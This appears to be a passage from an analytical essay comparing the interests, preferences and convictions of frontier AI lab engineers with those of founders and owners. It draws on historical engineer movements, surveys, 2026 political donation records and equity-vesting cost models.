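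Under Newell and his deputy, the association grew from 2,300 members in January 1919 to 20,000 in September 1920. Layton attributes some of this growth to a more militant stand on members' material welfare, such as support for licensing, which would have limited the number of engineers. But rival reformers who distrusted Newell set up another federation in 1920, and rebels inside the association abolished his post in 1921. The end of post-war inflation and the defeat of organised labour improved young engineers' economic position. By mid-1922 more than a quarter of the members were over three months behind with their dues, and membership later settled at about 5,000.

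These dates suggest that many members had joined for better pay and jobs, and that planning society was mainly their leaders' idea. They also count against Veblen's belief that an outlook learned from machines would unite engineers against finance. The young engineers' grievance was over their own position in the job market, and it faded when that position improved. Kline (2008), in *From Progressivism to Engineering Studies*, judges that Layton's later book on the revolt still has a prominent place in the history of engineering, although later historians have revised its account of how engineering became a profession.

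### Field studies, unions and surveys

American engineers never unionised on a large scale. *Pathways from Engineering Programs to Labor Unions* (Valle, Stepback and colleagues, 2024) puts the share in unions at about 7%, down from a peak of roughly 10% between the late 1940s and late 1950s. Even the peak was not much of a revolt against owners, because engineers formed many of those unions to avoid being absorbed into industrial unions of manual workers, whom they considered beneath them.

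Valle and colleagues want more engineers to unionise, and they draw on a comparison of Britain and the United States by Peter Meiksins and Chris Smith. Meiksins and Smith gave five reasons for the low American figure:

- engineers' concern with their status above manual workers
- a professional ideal that accepted the owners' right to direct them
- the early organisation of engineers into management and professional societies, at a time when they already had high standing
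- unions' lack of interest in recruiting them
- a climate hostile to unions in general

They rejected the idea that professionals and unions are incompatible. If they are right, engineers' loyalty depends as much on their country's institutions as on their class position, and could change if those institutions change.

For *Mechanics of the Middle Class* (1985), the sociologist Robert Zussman interviewed and observed American engineers at a traditional metalworking firm and an advanced electronics firm. Comparing the two helped test a prediction by French theorists of a "new working class" that discontent would be greatest in the most advanced industries. Zussman found that engineers at both firms were partly labour and partly management, and he described them as a "working middle class". Their politics grew out of where they lived as well as their jobs.

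Peter Whalley made a similar study in Britain, where unions were more common among engineers. In *Social Production of Technical Work* (1986), he concluded that engineers are best understood as trusted workers. Employers cannot easily supervise work that depends on an engineer's own judgement, so they offer good pay and a career in exchange for loyalty. On this account, autonomy at work is part of the arrangement that keeps engineers loyal, not a sign that owners are losing control of them. Whalley studied only a few firms, which cannot represent a whole profession, but his explanation fits rather well with the freedom that frontier labs give their researchers.

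Steven Brint tested the new class thesis on a much larger scale, using surveys of political opinion. In early work, Brint found that American professionals were fairly liberal on personal morality and civil liberties but conservative on most economic policy. Brint concluded in *In an Age of Experts* (1994) that professionals' politics were less distinctive than other writers had claimed, and much closer to those of business owners and executives than most people had assumed.

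Brint has since revised part of this picture with Curran and Mahutga. *Are U.S. Professionals and Managers More Left Than Blue-Collar Workers?* (2022) examined 15 attitudes in the General Social Survey, a repeated national survey of American adults, between 1974 and 2018. Professionals and managers had become more liberal on two thirds of them and were now at least as liberal as blue-collar workers on 13. Brint told UC Riverside (2022) that the issues on which they had become more liberal included limits on corporations' social and economic influence.

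This gives Gouldner some belated support. Gulf News' *Why are the highly educated so liberal?*, an opinion piece by a writer who analysed the same survey, reports that Americans with advanced degrees have become more supportive of redistribution. It calls the most educated professionals a reliably liberal grouping, if not a new class. Yet Brint, Curran and Mahutga also found that high incomes limit professionals' economic liberalism, and few employees earn as much as senior AI researchers. A liberal survey answer also doesn't show that someone would oppose their own employer, and AI engineers are a tiny and unusual subset of professionals and managers.

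### Which causes still hold at frontier labs

Promotion did a lot to keep earlier engineers loyal. Veblen noticed that the older generation had come to see industry as a way of making money, and Layton describes the results when such men ran the engineers' own societies. An ambitious engineer could gain power individually by becoming an executive, and the profession then lost a possible leader to management. Frontier labs offer the same route, and their rapid growth keeps creating management posts. A research manager who allocates chips is already a manager in Burnham's sense. But promotion at Meta or Anthropic brings authority over other staff without any share of the founders' controlling vote.

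Earlier engineers also worked for thousands of different employers. Veblen called them "a scattering lot of fairly contented subalterns", and Newell spent years trying to bring their societies together. Dispersion is a much smaller obstacle in frontier AI. Veblen thought a takeover would need several thousand technicians spread across a whole country, whereas the handful of frontier labs employ only a few thousand AI engineers in total. These engineers still work for rivals, though, so a stoppage at one lab would mostly help the others, unlike the strike across all of industry that Veblen imagined.

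The effect of professional identity is harder to judge. It led American engineers to look down on manual workers and to see management as their natural future. AI engineers have no licensing body and no equivalent of the four old societies to teach them these attitudes. Many come from academic research, where a student can contradict a professor if the evidence is good enough. This is close to Gouldner's culture of critical discourse, and it might make them quicker to question an order. But it gives them no particular tie to contractors, so the old distance between engineers and other workers could easily survive.

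Share ownership discourages technical experts from revolting against owners more now than it did in 1919. Veblen thought that Americans admired absentee ownership because nearly everyone hoped to live off investments one day. For a senior AI researcher, this is now a realistic prospect. Veblen's remedy was to cancel all corporate securities, which would wipe out a researcher's $20 million in vested shares along with the owners' billions. Such a researcher has a strong financial reason not to join Veblen's revolt, whatever they think of the founders.

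Founder control is a different problem for these theories, most of which assumed that owners were absent, scattered or ignorant of the work. Berle and Means expected a growing company to end up with no dominant shareholder, but the founders of Meta and Alphabet still hold most of the votes through special shares, even though both companies have grown enormously. Berle and Means knew of such arrangements, which they called control through a "legal device". They put about a fifth of their 200 companies in that group, but thought the trend was towards control by managers. Profit and control have separated at Meta and Alphabet, as they said, but control has stayed with the founders instead of passing to salaried experts.

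Many leaders of frontier labs also understand the technical work. Veblen wrote that in the early machine age the people who designed equipment often also managed the money, and that engineers and businessmen grew apart only as industry became more complex. Anthropic's co-founders are closer to that early pattern than to the bankers Veblen complained about. A founder who has trained models can answer a researcher's objection with technical arguments, so critical discourse may strengthen the founder's authority as easily as weaken it. Veblen would still have counted the co-founders as absentee owners, because his definition included any owner who needs other people to work the property. That seems right about their legal position, but it doesn't explain why their staff might trust them.

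The dispute over output has also changed. In Veblen's account, owners held production back and engineers wanted to increase it. Frontier labs are spending heavily to build more capable models, and staff who have objected to military contracts have asked their companies to do less. Engineers with that complaint can't promise the public, as Veblen did, that everyone would have more goods if engineers took over.

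OpenAI comes closest to what Berle and Means described. No founder has a majority of the votes, and the foundation that appoints the company's directors started out with nearly the same board as the company. The board therefore largely chooses itself, which is much like management control. But OpenAI lacks the protection that Galbraith's technostructure relied on, because it cannot pay for its chips from its own profits and has to keep raising money from investors. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI group can draw on advertising profits, but founders control both. If power goes to whoever supplies the scarcest input, as Galbraith thought, some of it now belongs to chip suppliers.

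## Interests, preferences and moral convictions: what AI engineers want

Veblen expected engineers to want more output, Newell's young members mostly wanted better pay, and AI staff who object to military contracts want their companies to do less. These are different kinds of wants, although people call them all the engineers' "interests". An interest depends on a person's position, a preference is what the person would choose, and a moral conviction is something the person would make sacrifices to uphold.

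### A test for each

A decision by the lab is in the interest of anyone in an engineer's position if it would also benefit someone else who took over that engineer's job, contract and shares. By this test, a rise in the share price is in the interest of every engineer who owns shares, even one who plans to give the money away.

The test for a preference is how someone would vote in secret, without having to give anything up. An anonymous survey comes close to this, unlike a show of hands in front of a manager, where people may vote for whatever keeps them out of trouble.

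An engineer holds a moral conviction if they give something up for it, such as a bonus or a promotion, stick to the choice as the sacrifice grows, and think it would be wrong for others to act differently. The last condition is needed because people also give up a lot for things with no moral content, like a house near the sea. For example, an engineer who turns down weapons work because it is dull has a strong preference, but it would be a conviction if they also objected to a colleague doing it.

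### A researcher who objects to weapons work

Suppose a researcher has $3 million in vested and unvested shares in her lab. The lab is considering a weapons contract that would raise the share price by 2% and change nothing else about her position. The contract would make her $60,000 richer, so it is in her interest, as it is in the owners'. She would still vote against it in a secret ballot, so her preference is opposed to theirs.

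Whether she has a conviction depends on what she does if the lab signs. An anonymous petition costs her nothing and adds little to what the vote showed. Resigning costs her the unvested shares, now worth $1.02 million, but a rival lab may make up some of the loss:

net cost of leaving = shares and pay given up − shares and pay from the next employer

If the rival pays the same salary and offers $900,000 in new shares, leaving costs her $120,000. Her resignation shows that she would pay at least $120,000 to avoid the contract, much less than the headline figure of $1.02 million. The same resignation would be stronger evidence from someone no other lab wanted to hire.

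An engineer's objection to her lab's weapons contract is better described as a preference or a moral conviction than as a conflict of interests. If the owners gave her more shares, she would have a greater financial interest in the contract, but her objection would stay the same. Excusing her from the project would be enough if she only disliked the work, but not if she thought the lab should not build weapons at all.

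Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, publicly resigned in July 2026 over the company's AI contract with the Pentagon. A resignation is better evidence of conviction than a signature, although its strength depends on what Turner gave up and could earn elsewhere. It also doesn't show how many colleagues agreed. A 2019 survey of 524 machine learning researchers by Baobao Zhang and colleagues found overwhelming opposition to work on lethal autonomous weapons, but much less opposition to other military uses, such as logistics. Few of those researchers worked at today's frontier labs, and they gave up nothing by answering.

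### Opposed interests and different priorities

Interests are opposed, or antagonistic in Sørensen's term, when one side gains at the other's expense. They differ only in weight when both sides gain from the same things but would trade them off differently. Most of the likely disputes between AI engineers and owners are of the second, milder kind.

Pay is the clearest exception, because a dollar more in salary is a dollar less in profit if nothing else changes. But the conflict is milder than in most industries, since a lab like Anthropic spends far more on computing than on staff. An owner who fears losing a good researcher can often afford to raise their pay.

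Researchers and lab owners both gain from publishing some research, but researchers will usually want to publish more of it. A published paper makes its writers better known to other employers, and it also helps the lab recruit. But rivals can copy a published method, and the owners bear most of that loss.

It is less obvious which side's time horizon makes it more cautious. A shortcut that raises revenue this year but is likely to cause a scandal in six years would benefit a new hire who expects to sell all their shares within four years. It would probably hurt an Anthropic co-founder who means to keep control for decades. An investor who wants to sell soon would side with the new hire, so the owners themselves can be divided.

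Exposure to blame is even harder to compare between engineers and owners. An investor with many holdings can absorb a disaster at one lab, whereas a safety researcher who approved the model may be blamed for it in every later job. Founders are more famous than their staff and may suffer more than investors or researchers. Engineers can also be blamed for being too careful. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a study in which AI workers kept safety concerns to themselves because they feared for their reputations. "AI workers" can include many people outside frontier labs, but the finding is a reason not to read silence in a meeting as agreement.

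### Surveys of experts, tech workers and founders

Good surveys of frontier lab staff are scarce, so most of the available figures cover larger groups. The Pew Research Center published a survey of 1,013 American AI experts in April 2025. Of these, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Experts at private companies were also more confident than university experts that companies would develop AI responsibly. Working for a company may make people trust companies, or people who distrust them may stay in universities. Either way, academics' opinions should not be taken as those of lab staff.

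The political scientist Niels Selling and his colleague Pontus Strimling compared the politics of American tech workers with those of employees in other sectors. In the Institute for Futures Studies' *Unique values among workers in tech*, Selling reports that only arts and entertainment had more liberal employees, and that no sector's employees were more hostile to the establishment. Tech leaders were less conservative than leaders in other industries, but the ideological gap between them and their employees was the fourth largest of the 18 sectors.

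Selling adds that the profile comes from the profession and not from tech firms, so a programmer at a bank would tend to have similar politics to one at Google. This makes it harder to explain these views by the workers' position in tech companies. According to the Institute for Futures Studies' *Why AI is so alert to racism*, Strimling describes tech workers as a middle-class layer that uses its privileged position to reform the system from within. Such reform falls well short of the revolt that Gouldner predicted.

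The American results only partly apply elsewhere. In *The high-tech elite?*, Be'ery and Epstein (2025) used the European Social Survey from 2012 to 2020 to study tech workers' basic values. They also found that tech workers had a liberal outlook and highly valued individualism and openness to change. But the workers were not completely distinct from other people, and they were not much alike as a group.

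On the owners' side, Brockmann, Drews and Torpey (2021), in *A class for itself?*, studied the 100 richest people in tech on a Forbes list from August 2017. Thirty of them had verified English-language Twitter accounts. The researchers compared how often certain words appeared in 49,790 tweets from these accounts and in the same number from ordinary American users. They also analysed the websites of 60 charitable foundations and the statements of 17 billionaires who had promised to give away at least half their wealth.

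The tech elite expressed a more meritocratic view of the world than ordinary users. They often promised to make the world better, but so did other very rich people. Brockmann and colleagues concluded that the tech elite could count as a class for itself, aware of its common interests. Their evidence seems thin, because word counts ignore context and a billionaire's public statements are partly advertising. The study also cannot settle anything about engineers, since it included only the very rich.

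A 2017 survey found that wealthy tech founders were more liberal than most Americans on trade, taxes and social issues but more conservative than most Republicans on regulation, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. American Affairs adds that they were sceptical of labour unions, and that 82% thought it was too hard to fire workers. Founders and their employees could thus vote for the same party and still disagree about who should be able to restrain a company. The New Republic's *The Stark Political Divide Between Tech CEOs and Their Employees* made a similar point in 2019, after tech workers campaigned against Pentagon contracts.

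### What researchers say in private

The journalist Jasmine Sun interviewed frontier lab researchers about their views, off the record and for about an hour each. Sun described the results in an 80,000 Hours podcast episode recorded in June 2026. Some of the researchers were friends and others strangers, so their answers can't show what percentage of researchers hold a given view. But people may be franker with Sun than in a meeting, and the interviews covered motives that most surveys miss.

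Sun asked people in the AI industry what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old with average grades. Almost everyone, whether libertarian, left-wing or uninterested in politics, had no idea. The great majority of people Sun knows in the industry expect AI to displace large numbers of workers within a few years. Sun also said it was not unusual for a lab researcher to put the chance that AI kills everyone at around 10%.

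When Sun asked why they kept building it, the most common answer was that the benefits, including an end to disease and much cheaper goods, would be worth the risk. Many also thought that someone would build very powerful AI whatever they did. They reasoned that if Anthropic stopped, OpenAI and Google would continue, so a worried researcher might as well stay and try to make the technology safer. Some also wanted a financial stake in the future, partly because they feared what automation would do to people without one. For lab staff, that stake usually means shares.

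The second of these answers does a lot to keep engineers and owners on the same side. In the weapons example, the researcher resigned out of conviction. If she had also believed that a rival would take the contract the next day, she might have concluded that resigning would cost her money and prevent nothing. She could then have stayed, even though her conviction was just as strong. The lack of protest at a lab is therefore weak evidence that its staff approve of what it does.

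Sun also thinks some executives talk about safety because researchers care about it, and that an executive who seemed not to care would struggle to hire the best researchers. If so, the labs' recruiters believe these convictions are real enough to affect where people work, and the owners' statements are a poor guide to how far they agree with their staff.

By the autumn of 2026, more of the disagreement was public. Fried and Mills (2026), in *AI's rebellion phase*, relayed a report that a small group of elite researchers at OpenAI and other labs had repeatedly clashed with company strategy. In November, Axios reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer thought their most capable internal models were safe to release (described in Parekh, 2026, *AI*). Staff were debating whether to keep future models inside the company, or even whether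 to train them. "Many" could mean a small minority, and some leaders share the worry. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark describes a statement supporting the development of ways to pace automated AI research. People from most of the big Western labs signed it, as did Anthropic's chief executive and chief scientists from several labs.

### Political donations in 2026

Political giving in the United States is unusually easy to study because the law requires campaigns and political committees to report the name and employer of anyone who gives them more than $200 in total. In this election cycle, a person can give a candidate for Congress at most $3,500 for the primary and $3,500 for the general election. Super PACs, committees that may not coordinate their spending with a candidate, can accept unlimited sums.

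Alex Bores's race for Congress in New York attracted more AI money than any other. Bores, who co-wrote a state law that imposes safety and reporting rules on the largest AI developers, narrowly lost the Democratic primary in June. In *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s*, an article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local, Pho and Waldron (2026) compared donations by staff and executives from January 2025 to June 2026.

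At Anthropic, employees and owners gave to the same side. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, gave $1 million to Public First, a committee that backs candidates who favour AI safety rules, and five employees together gave it $2.2 million. Another 45 employees gave a combined $254,000 directly to Bores, and the researcher Daniel Ziegler gave $790,000 to a separate group supporting him. The company backed the same side, giving $40 million to an affiliated nonprofit, according to Transformer's donation-tracking page, *Anthropic*. But Tom Brown, one of the seven founders, gave $250,000 to a Republican super PAC, according to *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes* (Shultz, 2026).

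OpenAI's president and co-founder, Greg Brockman, and members of its staff gave to opposite sides. Brockman and his wife Anna gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC network that supports AI-friendly candidates and spent millions against Bores. Two OpenAI employees gave $205,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC founded partly to counter Leading the Future, and one of them gave another $200,000 to a group supporting Bores. Sixteen employees gave Bores $86,000 directly, and 17 gave $93,000 to Scott Wiener, a California candidate who had written AI safety bills. These staff donations total about $584,000.

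Brockman also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., the main super PAC supporting Donald Trump, almost a quarter of the $102 million it raised in the second half of 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman donates $25 million to Trump's MAGA Inc*. Brockman said he wanted to encourage government support for AI while the technology was getting bad press, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI President Defends Trump Donations, Refuses to Comment on ICE* recounts. The Decoder notes that OpenAI also stood to gain from the lighter regulation Trump had promised. Brockman may sincerely believe in the cause, but it also serves his interests as a founder, so the gift cannot show whether belief or interest mattered more.

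Leading the Future had expected another $25 million from the Brockmans in 2026. In June, Brockman told staff in an internal message that there were no plans to give more, and apologised that the group had become "so much of a distraction for people here". *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that employees had criticised the first gift as an attempt by OpenAI's leaders to block regulation. Guardrails Alliance credited pressure from inside and outside the company for the change, though it had an obvious interest in saying so.

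The split is narrower than one between OpenAI and its workforce. OpenAI says in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* that it has given nothing to super PACs or candidates, and that employees who donate speak only for themselves. Fearn (2026) notes in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* that Leading the Future also denies opposing all regulation and says it wants federal rules.

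### What the donations can and cannot show

Donations are good evidence of individual donors' preferences, and large ones can reveal conviction. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, an OpenAI research engineer, gave at least $428,000 to two super PACs and three candidates, by Fearn's count. Few people would give that much to support a view they didn't hold strongly. A $7,000 gift from someone paid $700,000 a year is weaker evidence of conviction, because it is only 1% of their salary.

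Political donations are bad evidence of what most staff think. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* counted 302 direct donations from Anthropic employees by the end of March 2026, worth more than $880,000, or over $12,500 per donor. That implies about 70 donors, at a company that had 5,300 employees by September. At Google DeepMind, one engineer gave $250,000 of the roughly $320,000 that staff gave to federal races. People who agree with their chief executive, or don't care about politics, may see no reason to give.

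Dollar totals are even less representative. In early June, Transformer's *OpenAI* recorded $12.6 million in donations from people at the company, more than 99% of it from Brockman's gift to Leading the Future. But by number, nearly all the donations went to Bores or Wiener. The filings also contain mistakes. Transformer found one donor still listed at OpenAI after moving to Anthropic in 2024.

It is also hard to tell from a donation whether the donor acted from conviction or interest. Many of OpenAI's largest donors work on safety, and rules that require more safety work would make their skills more valuable. Cerón Uribe said that four years of safety research could be wasted unless it led to rules that hold companies accountable, which is both a moral argument and a wish for one's own work to count. The motives of Anthropic's donors are even harder to interpret, because these donors support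 the same side as their employer. The OpenAI donors at least opposed a powerful person at their own company, and did so under their own names. They could also lose money on their shares if stricter rules slowed the company down. Of the cases in the donation records, theirs is the closest to that of the researcher who votes against the weapons contract.

The table sorts the main issues by how staff and owners compare. For a few issues, nobody has measured their opinions, so the comparison is based on their positions as employees and owners.

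| Issue | Basis | Staff compared with owners |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Continuing to build frontier AI | Sun's interviews | Agreement, with serious worries among staff |
| Having a financial stake in AI | Sun's interviews | Agreement |
| Dividing revenue between pay and profit | Their positions | Opposition, softened by share ownership |
| Research credit, time horizon and blame | Their positions | Difference of degree |
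| Politics in general | Selling and Strimling's comparison of sectors | Difference of degree |
| Developing the means to pace AI research | The joint statement Clark describes | Agreement among those who signed |
| Releasing the strongest internal models | Anonymous accounts from two labs | Unclear, since some leaders are worried too |
| AI safety rules, at Anthropic | Donations | Agreement among donors |
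| AI safety rules, at OpenAI | Donations | Opposition between staff donors and Brockman |
| Military contracts | Turner's resignation | Opposition from some staff, number unknown |

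## How company shares tie engineers to owners

In the weapons example, the researcher stood to gain $60,000 if her lab signed the contract and to lose $1.02 million by resigning over it. Both sums came from her shares rather than her salary. Labs pay in shares partly so that staff gain when the owners do and lose money by leaving.

### From a job offer to money in the bank

Anthropic was advertising salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 a year for senior software engineers in August 2026, according to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*.

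The lab also grants engineers shares, usually through stock options or restricted stock units. A stock option lets an engineer buy a share later at a price the lab sets at the time of the grant. If that price is $3 and the share later trades at $83, the option is worth $80. A restricted stock unit is a promise to hand over the share itself, so it keeps some value as long as the share does.

Employees earn either kind of equity by staying at the company, a process called vesting. On a common schedule, a $4 million grant vests over four years. Nothing vests during the first 12 months, known as the cliff, then a quarter vests at once and the rest follows in instalments. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI cut its cliff to six months in April 2025 and ended it that December, partly so that new staff could take risks without fear of being dismissed before they received any shares. That makes it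 safer for new hires to object to something in their first year. The rest of the grant still depends on staying, and labs often make further grants to people they want to keep, so an employee may always have some unvested equity.

Vested shares in a private company are hard to sell because they have no public market. Labs therefore organise sales called tender offers, in which the lab or investors it chooses buy shares from staff at a set price. The lab decides when to hold a sale, who may take part and how much each person may sell.

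Going public removes most of this control, since staff can then sell to anyone through the stock exchange. They usually have to wait until the end of a lock-up, a period in which existing holders agree not to sell. Before Anthropic's listing, The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* reported that the company was considering both longer lock-ups than usual and letting existing holders sell some shares in the offering itself.

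Paying staff in new shares also lets a company with large losses save its cash for chips. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) reports that OpenAI lost about $38.5 billion in 2025, based on audited accounts that Zitron saw. Existing owners bear the cost of new shares, because each one makes their part of the company smaller.

### What staff at OpenAI and Anthropic hold

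OpenAI's roughly 4,000 employees received an average of $1.5 million each in share-based pay in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2026). TechSpot gives a projection that this pay would equal 46% of the year's revenue, compared with 15% at Google and 6% at Facebook before they went public. The staff's share of OpenAI is harder to determine because the company's 2025 ownership breakdown combined employees and outside investors in a single 47% block.

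Share sales have quickly turned some of this pay into cash. In October 2025, more than 600 current and former OpenAI employees sold shares, and dozens made $30 million each, according to Keegan (*OpenAI employees are cashing out their shares, dozens making $30 million each*). Moneywise reports that OpenAI had tripled its limit of $10 million per seller because it frustrated the company's top researchers and engineers. Only people who had held their shares for two years could sell. By June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic staff had cashed out a combined $14 billion, according to Wilson (2026, *AI liquidity*). Two months later, OpenAI bought back another $7 billion of shares from its employees, according to Rahmoune (2026, *OpenAI rachète pour 7 milliards de dollars d'actions auprès de ses employés*).

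Anthropic's figures are more precise because it had to publish them. Its final prospectus lists 1.77 billion shares under employee options and 1.03 billion restricted stock units, together worth $232.5 billion at the offer price of $83 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion*, 2026). Lichtenberg estimates from the filing that the company has about 16.9 billion shares, counting every option and convertible loan (*Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, 2026). The staff awards are therefore about a sixth of Anthropic, not counting any shares employees already own outright, compared with a tenth for the seven co-founders.

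The awards average $43.9 million per employee across 5,300 employees, before tax and the small cost of exercising the options. The prospectus gives only totals, but *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports estimates from a model that nearly every employee became a millionaire on paper, up to 2,800 passed $10 million, and about 600 early employees passed $100 million. If those estimates are right, the typical holding is probably close to $10 million, less than a quarter of the average.

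### The cost of a delay and the cost of resigning

Suppose some of a lab's staff want to delay a new model for safety reasons. Let S be the value of all an employee's shares and U the part that has not vested. Let d be the fraction by which the delay would lower the company's value, and R what a new employer would pay to replace the lost shares. Then:

cost of supporting the delay = d × S

cost of resigning = U − R

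An engineer with $6 million in shares, of which $4 million is unvested, would lose $0.6 million by supporting a delay that lowered the company's value by 10%. Resigning in protest would cost the engineer $4 million, nearly seven times as much, if no new employer replaced the lost shares.

The table shows the same calculation for a new hire, for the researcher with $20 million in vested shares and for a founder whose $6 billion in shares is assumed to be fully vested.

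| Person | All shares (S) | Unvested (U) | Cost of a 10% fall | Cost of resigning if R = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New hire | $1.5 million | $1.5 million | $150,000 | $1.5 million |
| Engineer | $6 million | $4 million | $600,000 | $4 million |
| Researcher | $20 million | None | $2 million | None |
| Founder | $6 billion | None | $600 million | None |

The new hire would lose ten times as much money by resigning as from the delay. The researcher and the founder could resign without losing any shares, but a delay would cost them more than it would cost anyone else at the lab, at least in dollars. Vesting therefore reduces how much employees lose by leaving, but not how much they lose if the lab slows down.

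None of Anthropic's restricted stock units had vested by the day of its listing, according to EconoTimes. They were worth about $85 billion at the offer price, or $16 million per employee. A 10% fall in the share price would cost the average employee roughly $4.4 million. Resigning would cost that employee at least 3.7 times as much, because they would forfeit the unvested units, and more if some of their options were also unvested.

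The result depends heavily on R. If a rival lab offered the engineer more than $3.4 million in new shares, resigning would be the cheaper choice. Setting R = 0 is appropriate for an engineer who leaves for a university or a charity, or who objects to what every lab is doing.

The model also treats the engineer's support as if it settled the matter. One engineer among thousands rarely decides whether a lab delays a model, but may lose the job for arguing about it. Let p be the chance that one person's support brings about the delay, and q the chance that speaking up gets that person dismissed. Then:

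expected cost of speaking up = p × d × S + q × (U − R)

Suppose an engineer who speaks up has a 1% chance (p) of getting the delay and a 5% chance (q) of being dismissed. The expected loss is then $6,000 from a lower share price and $200,000 from dismissal. These probabilities are invented, but p will be tiny for almost anyone without a senior post, so the risk of losing unvested shares probably does more to keep a single engineer quiet than the risk of a lower share price. If a thousand people speak up together, the lab cannot easily dismiss them all and they are much more likely to get the delay, so the fall in the share price becomes the larger worry. It is always the larger worry for a founder with the deciding vote, who can order the delay and cannot easily be dismissed.

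No one knows the right value of d. EconoTimes reports that safeguards against model theft delayed Anthropic's frontier training by more than a month, and that the company's prospectus warns investors that safety measures may slow it down. But a delay can also raise a company's value. If a delay cost 10% of the lab's value in lost sales but removed a 15% chance of a disaster that would bankrupt it, every shareholder should want the delay. Shares give engineers and owners the same reason to avoid accidents that would ruin the company, but give both little reason to care about harm the company would never have to pay for.

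### Why equal percentages do not make equal interests

The usual argument that shares align staff with owners is that a 10% fall in the share price takes the same fraction from everyone. Economists often assume that a person's satisfaction rises with the logarithm of their wealth, which gives the argument some support. On that assumption, the fall hurts a founder and an engineer equally if all their wealth is in shares.

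Founders and engineers can still want different things. Suppose the share price falls for a year after the delay and then recovers. A founder who never meant to sell has lost nothing, but an engineer who had to sell that year to buy a house has permanently lost 10%. Founders can also protect their way of life by selling very little. Anthropic's seven co-founders made nearly $2 billion from the listing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Listing Turns 5,300 Employees Into Paper Millionaires* (2026). That is about $280 million each, but less than 2% of their holdings at the offer price. Their remaining billions matter mostly for what they can fund and the standing they bring, whereas another million may still affect when an engineer can stop working.

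A founder who gives up $600 million by delaying a model chose the delay and still runs the company afterwards. An engineer may lose the same percentage because of a decision someone else made, so it is hard to say that the two have the same interest in the delay.

### Where shares fail to align the two sides

Most staff shares carry little or no power over the company, so a larger grant gives an engineer more to lose but hardly any more influence.

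Staff also have too much of their wealth in one place. An engineer with a salary from Anthropic and savings in its shares could lose both in the same month, whereas Amazon could lose its entire stake in Anthropic and still be an enormous retailer and cloud company. Tech Brew reports that dot-com companies often made staff wait to sell after a listing, and that much of their paper wealth was gone once prices collapsed. Other things being equal, staff should be more afraid than outside investors of a gamble that might destroy the company, which would make them a cautious influence, but they should fear a long pause as much as such a gamble.

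The obvious remedy is to sell early, which can set staff against owners who plan to hold. Someone who expects to sell in October gains from a launch that lifts the price in September, even if it causes trouble the following year. Frustration over OpenAI's old limit suggests that many senior people wanted to sell more. Tech Brew also mentions a fear that AI will leave anyone without savings in a "permanent underclass", which is a reason to want cash now.

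Anthropic's staff have lately done the opposite. In a 2026 share sale, some investors could spend only a fraction of the money they had set aside because employees would not sell their shares, according to SightsIn Plus. The employees may have remembered an earlier buyback, which valued the company at $61.5 billion and let people with two years' service sell up to a fifth of their shares, with a limit of $2 million, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. Cameron puts the company's value after its first day of trading at $1.27 trillion, about 20 times as much, although some of the increase is new investors' money. Whether staff are less patient than owners seems to depend mainly on how they expect the share price to move.

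Founders can also be paid when their staff are not. In an ordinary acquisition, one company buys all of another's shares, so an engineer with vested shares gets paid along with the founders. But a large company can instead hire the founders and license the technology, without needing to buy anyone's shares.

Google did this in July 2025 with Windsurf, a start-up of about 250 people that made an AI coding tool. Google paid $2.4 billion to license its technology and hire the chief executive, Varun Mohan, the co-founder Douglas Chen and several dozen researchers and engineers, who joined Google DeepMind, but took no stake in the company. Press reports said about half the money went to Windsurf's investors and half to the people Google hired. Most of the staff were left with shares in a company that had just lost its leaders, and many recent hires got nothing from the deal.

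Three days later, a rival start-up called Cognition agreed to buy what remained of Windsurf. It said that every remaining employee would share in the proceeds, and that it would waive their vesting cliffs and speed up their vesting. The staff recovered something only because a second buyer chose to offer generous terms. Windsurf was much smaller than a frontier lab, and Anthropic's business would be harder to hire away. The case still shows that founders and engineers can hold the same kind of share and receive very different amounts from a deal when the buyer wants the founders more than the company.

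### Does wealth free staff to dissent?

Dario Amodei has reportedly expressed concern that large financial rewards make it harder for Anthropic to keep people who are committed to its mission. Interviewers now ask candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock fell to zero, according to an Axios report relayed by Fore. One candidate admitted that they would not be happy. Anyone who wants the job can guess which answer the company prefers, so Anthropic probably learns less from the question than it would like.

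The cost model suggests that the answer depends on the form the wealth takes. Employees with unvested shares lose a lot of money if they leave. Those who keep vested shares lose little by leaving, but a delay would still cost them a lot. Only selling reduces both costs, and an engineer who has sold everything and has no new grants can object to the owners' plans and risk only the job. This is why it matters that many Anthropic employees turned down a chance to sell shares and become less dependent on the share price.

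Charitable pledges may make founders only partly independent of their company's share price. If the founder with $6 billion had made the same 80% pledge as Anthropic's co-founders, a 10% fall would cost the founder $120 million personally instead of $600 million. The charities would lose the other $480 million, so a founder who cares about those charities still has a reason to want a high share price, and that reason may even feel stronger because it is no longer selfish.

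A matching scheme increases this effect. In early job adverts, Anthropic offered to donate three shares for each share an employee gave to charity, for up to half of the employee's grant. If the engineer with $6 million gave away half, the charities would receive $3 million in shares from the engineer and $9 million from the company. A 10% fall in the share price would then cost the engineer $0.3 million and the charities $1.2 million, which together is two and a half times the original loss of $0.6 million.

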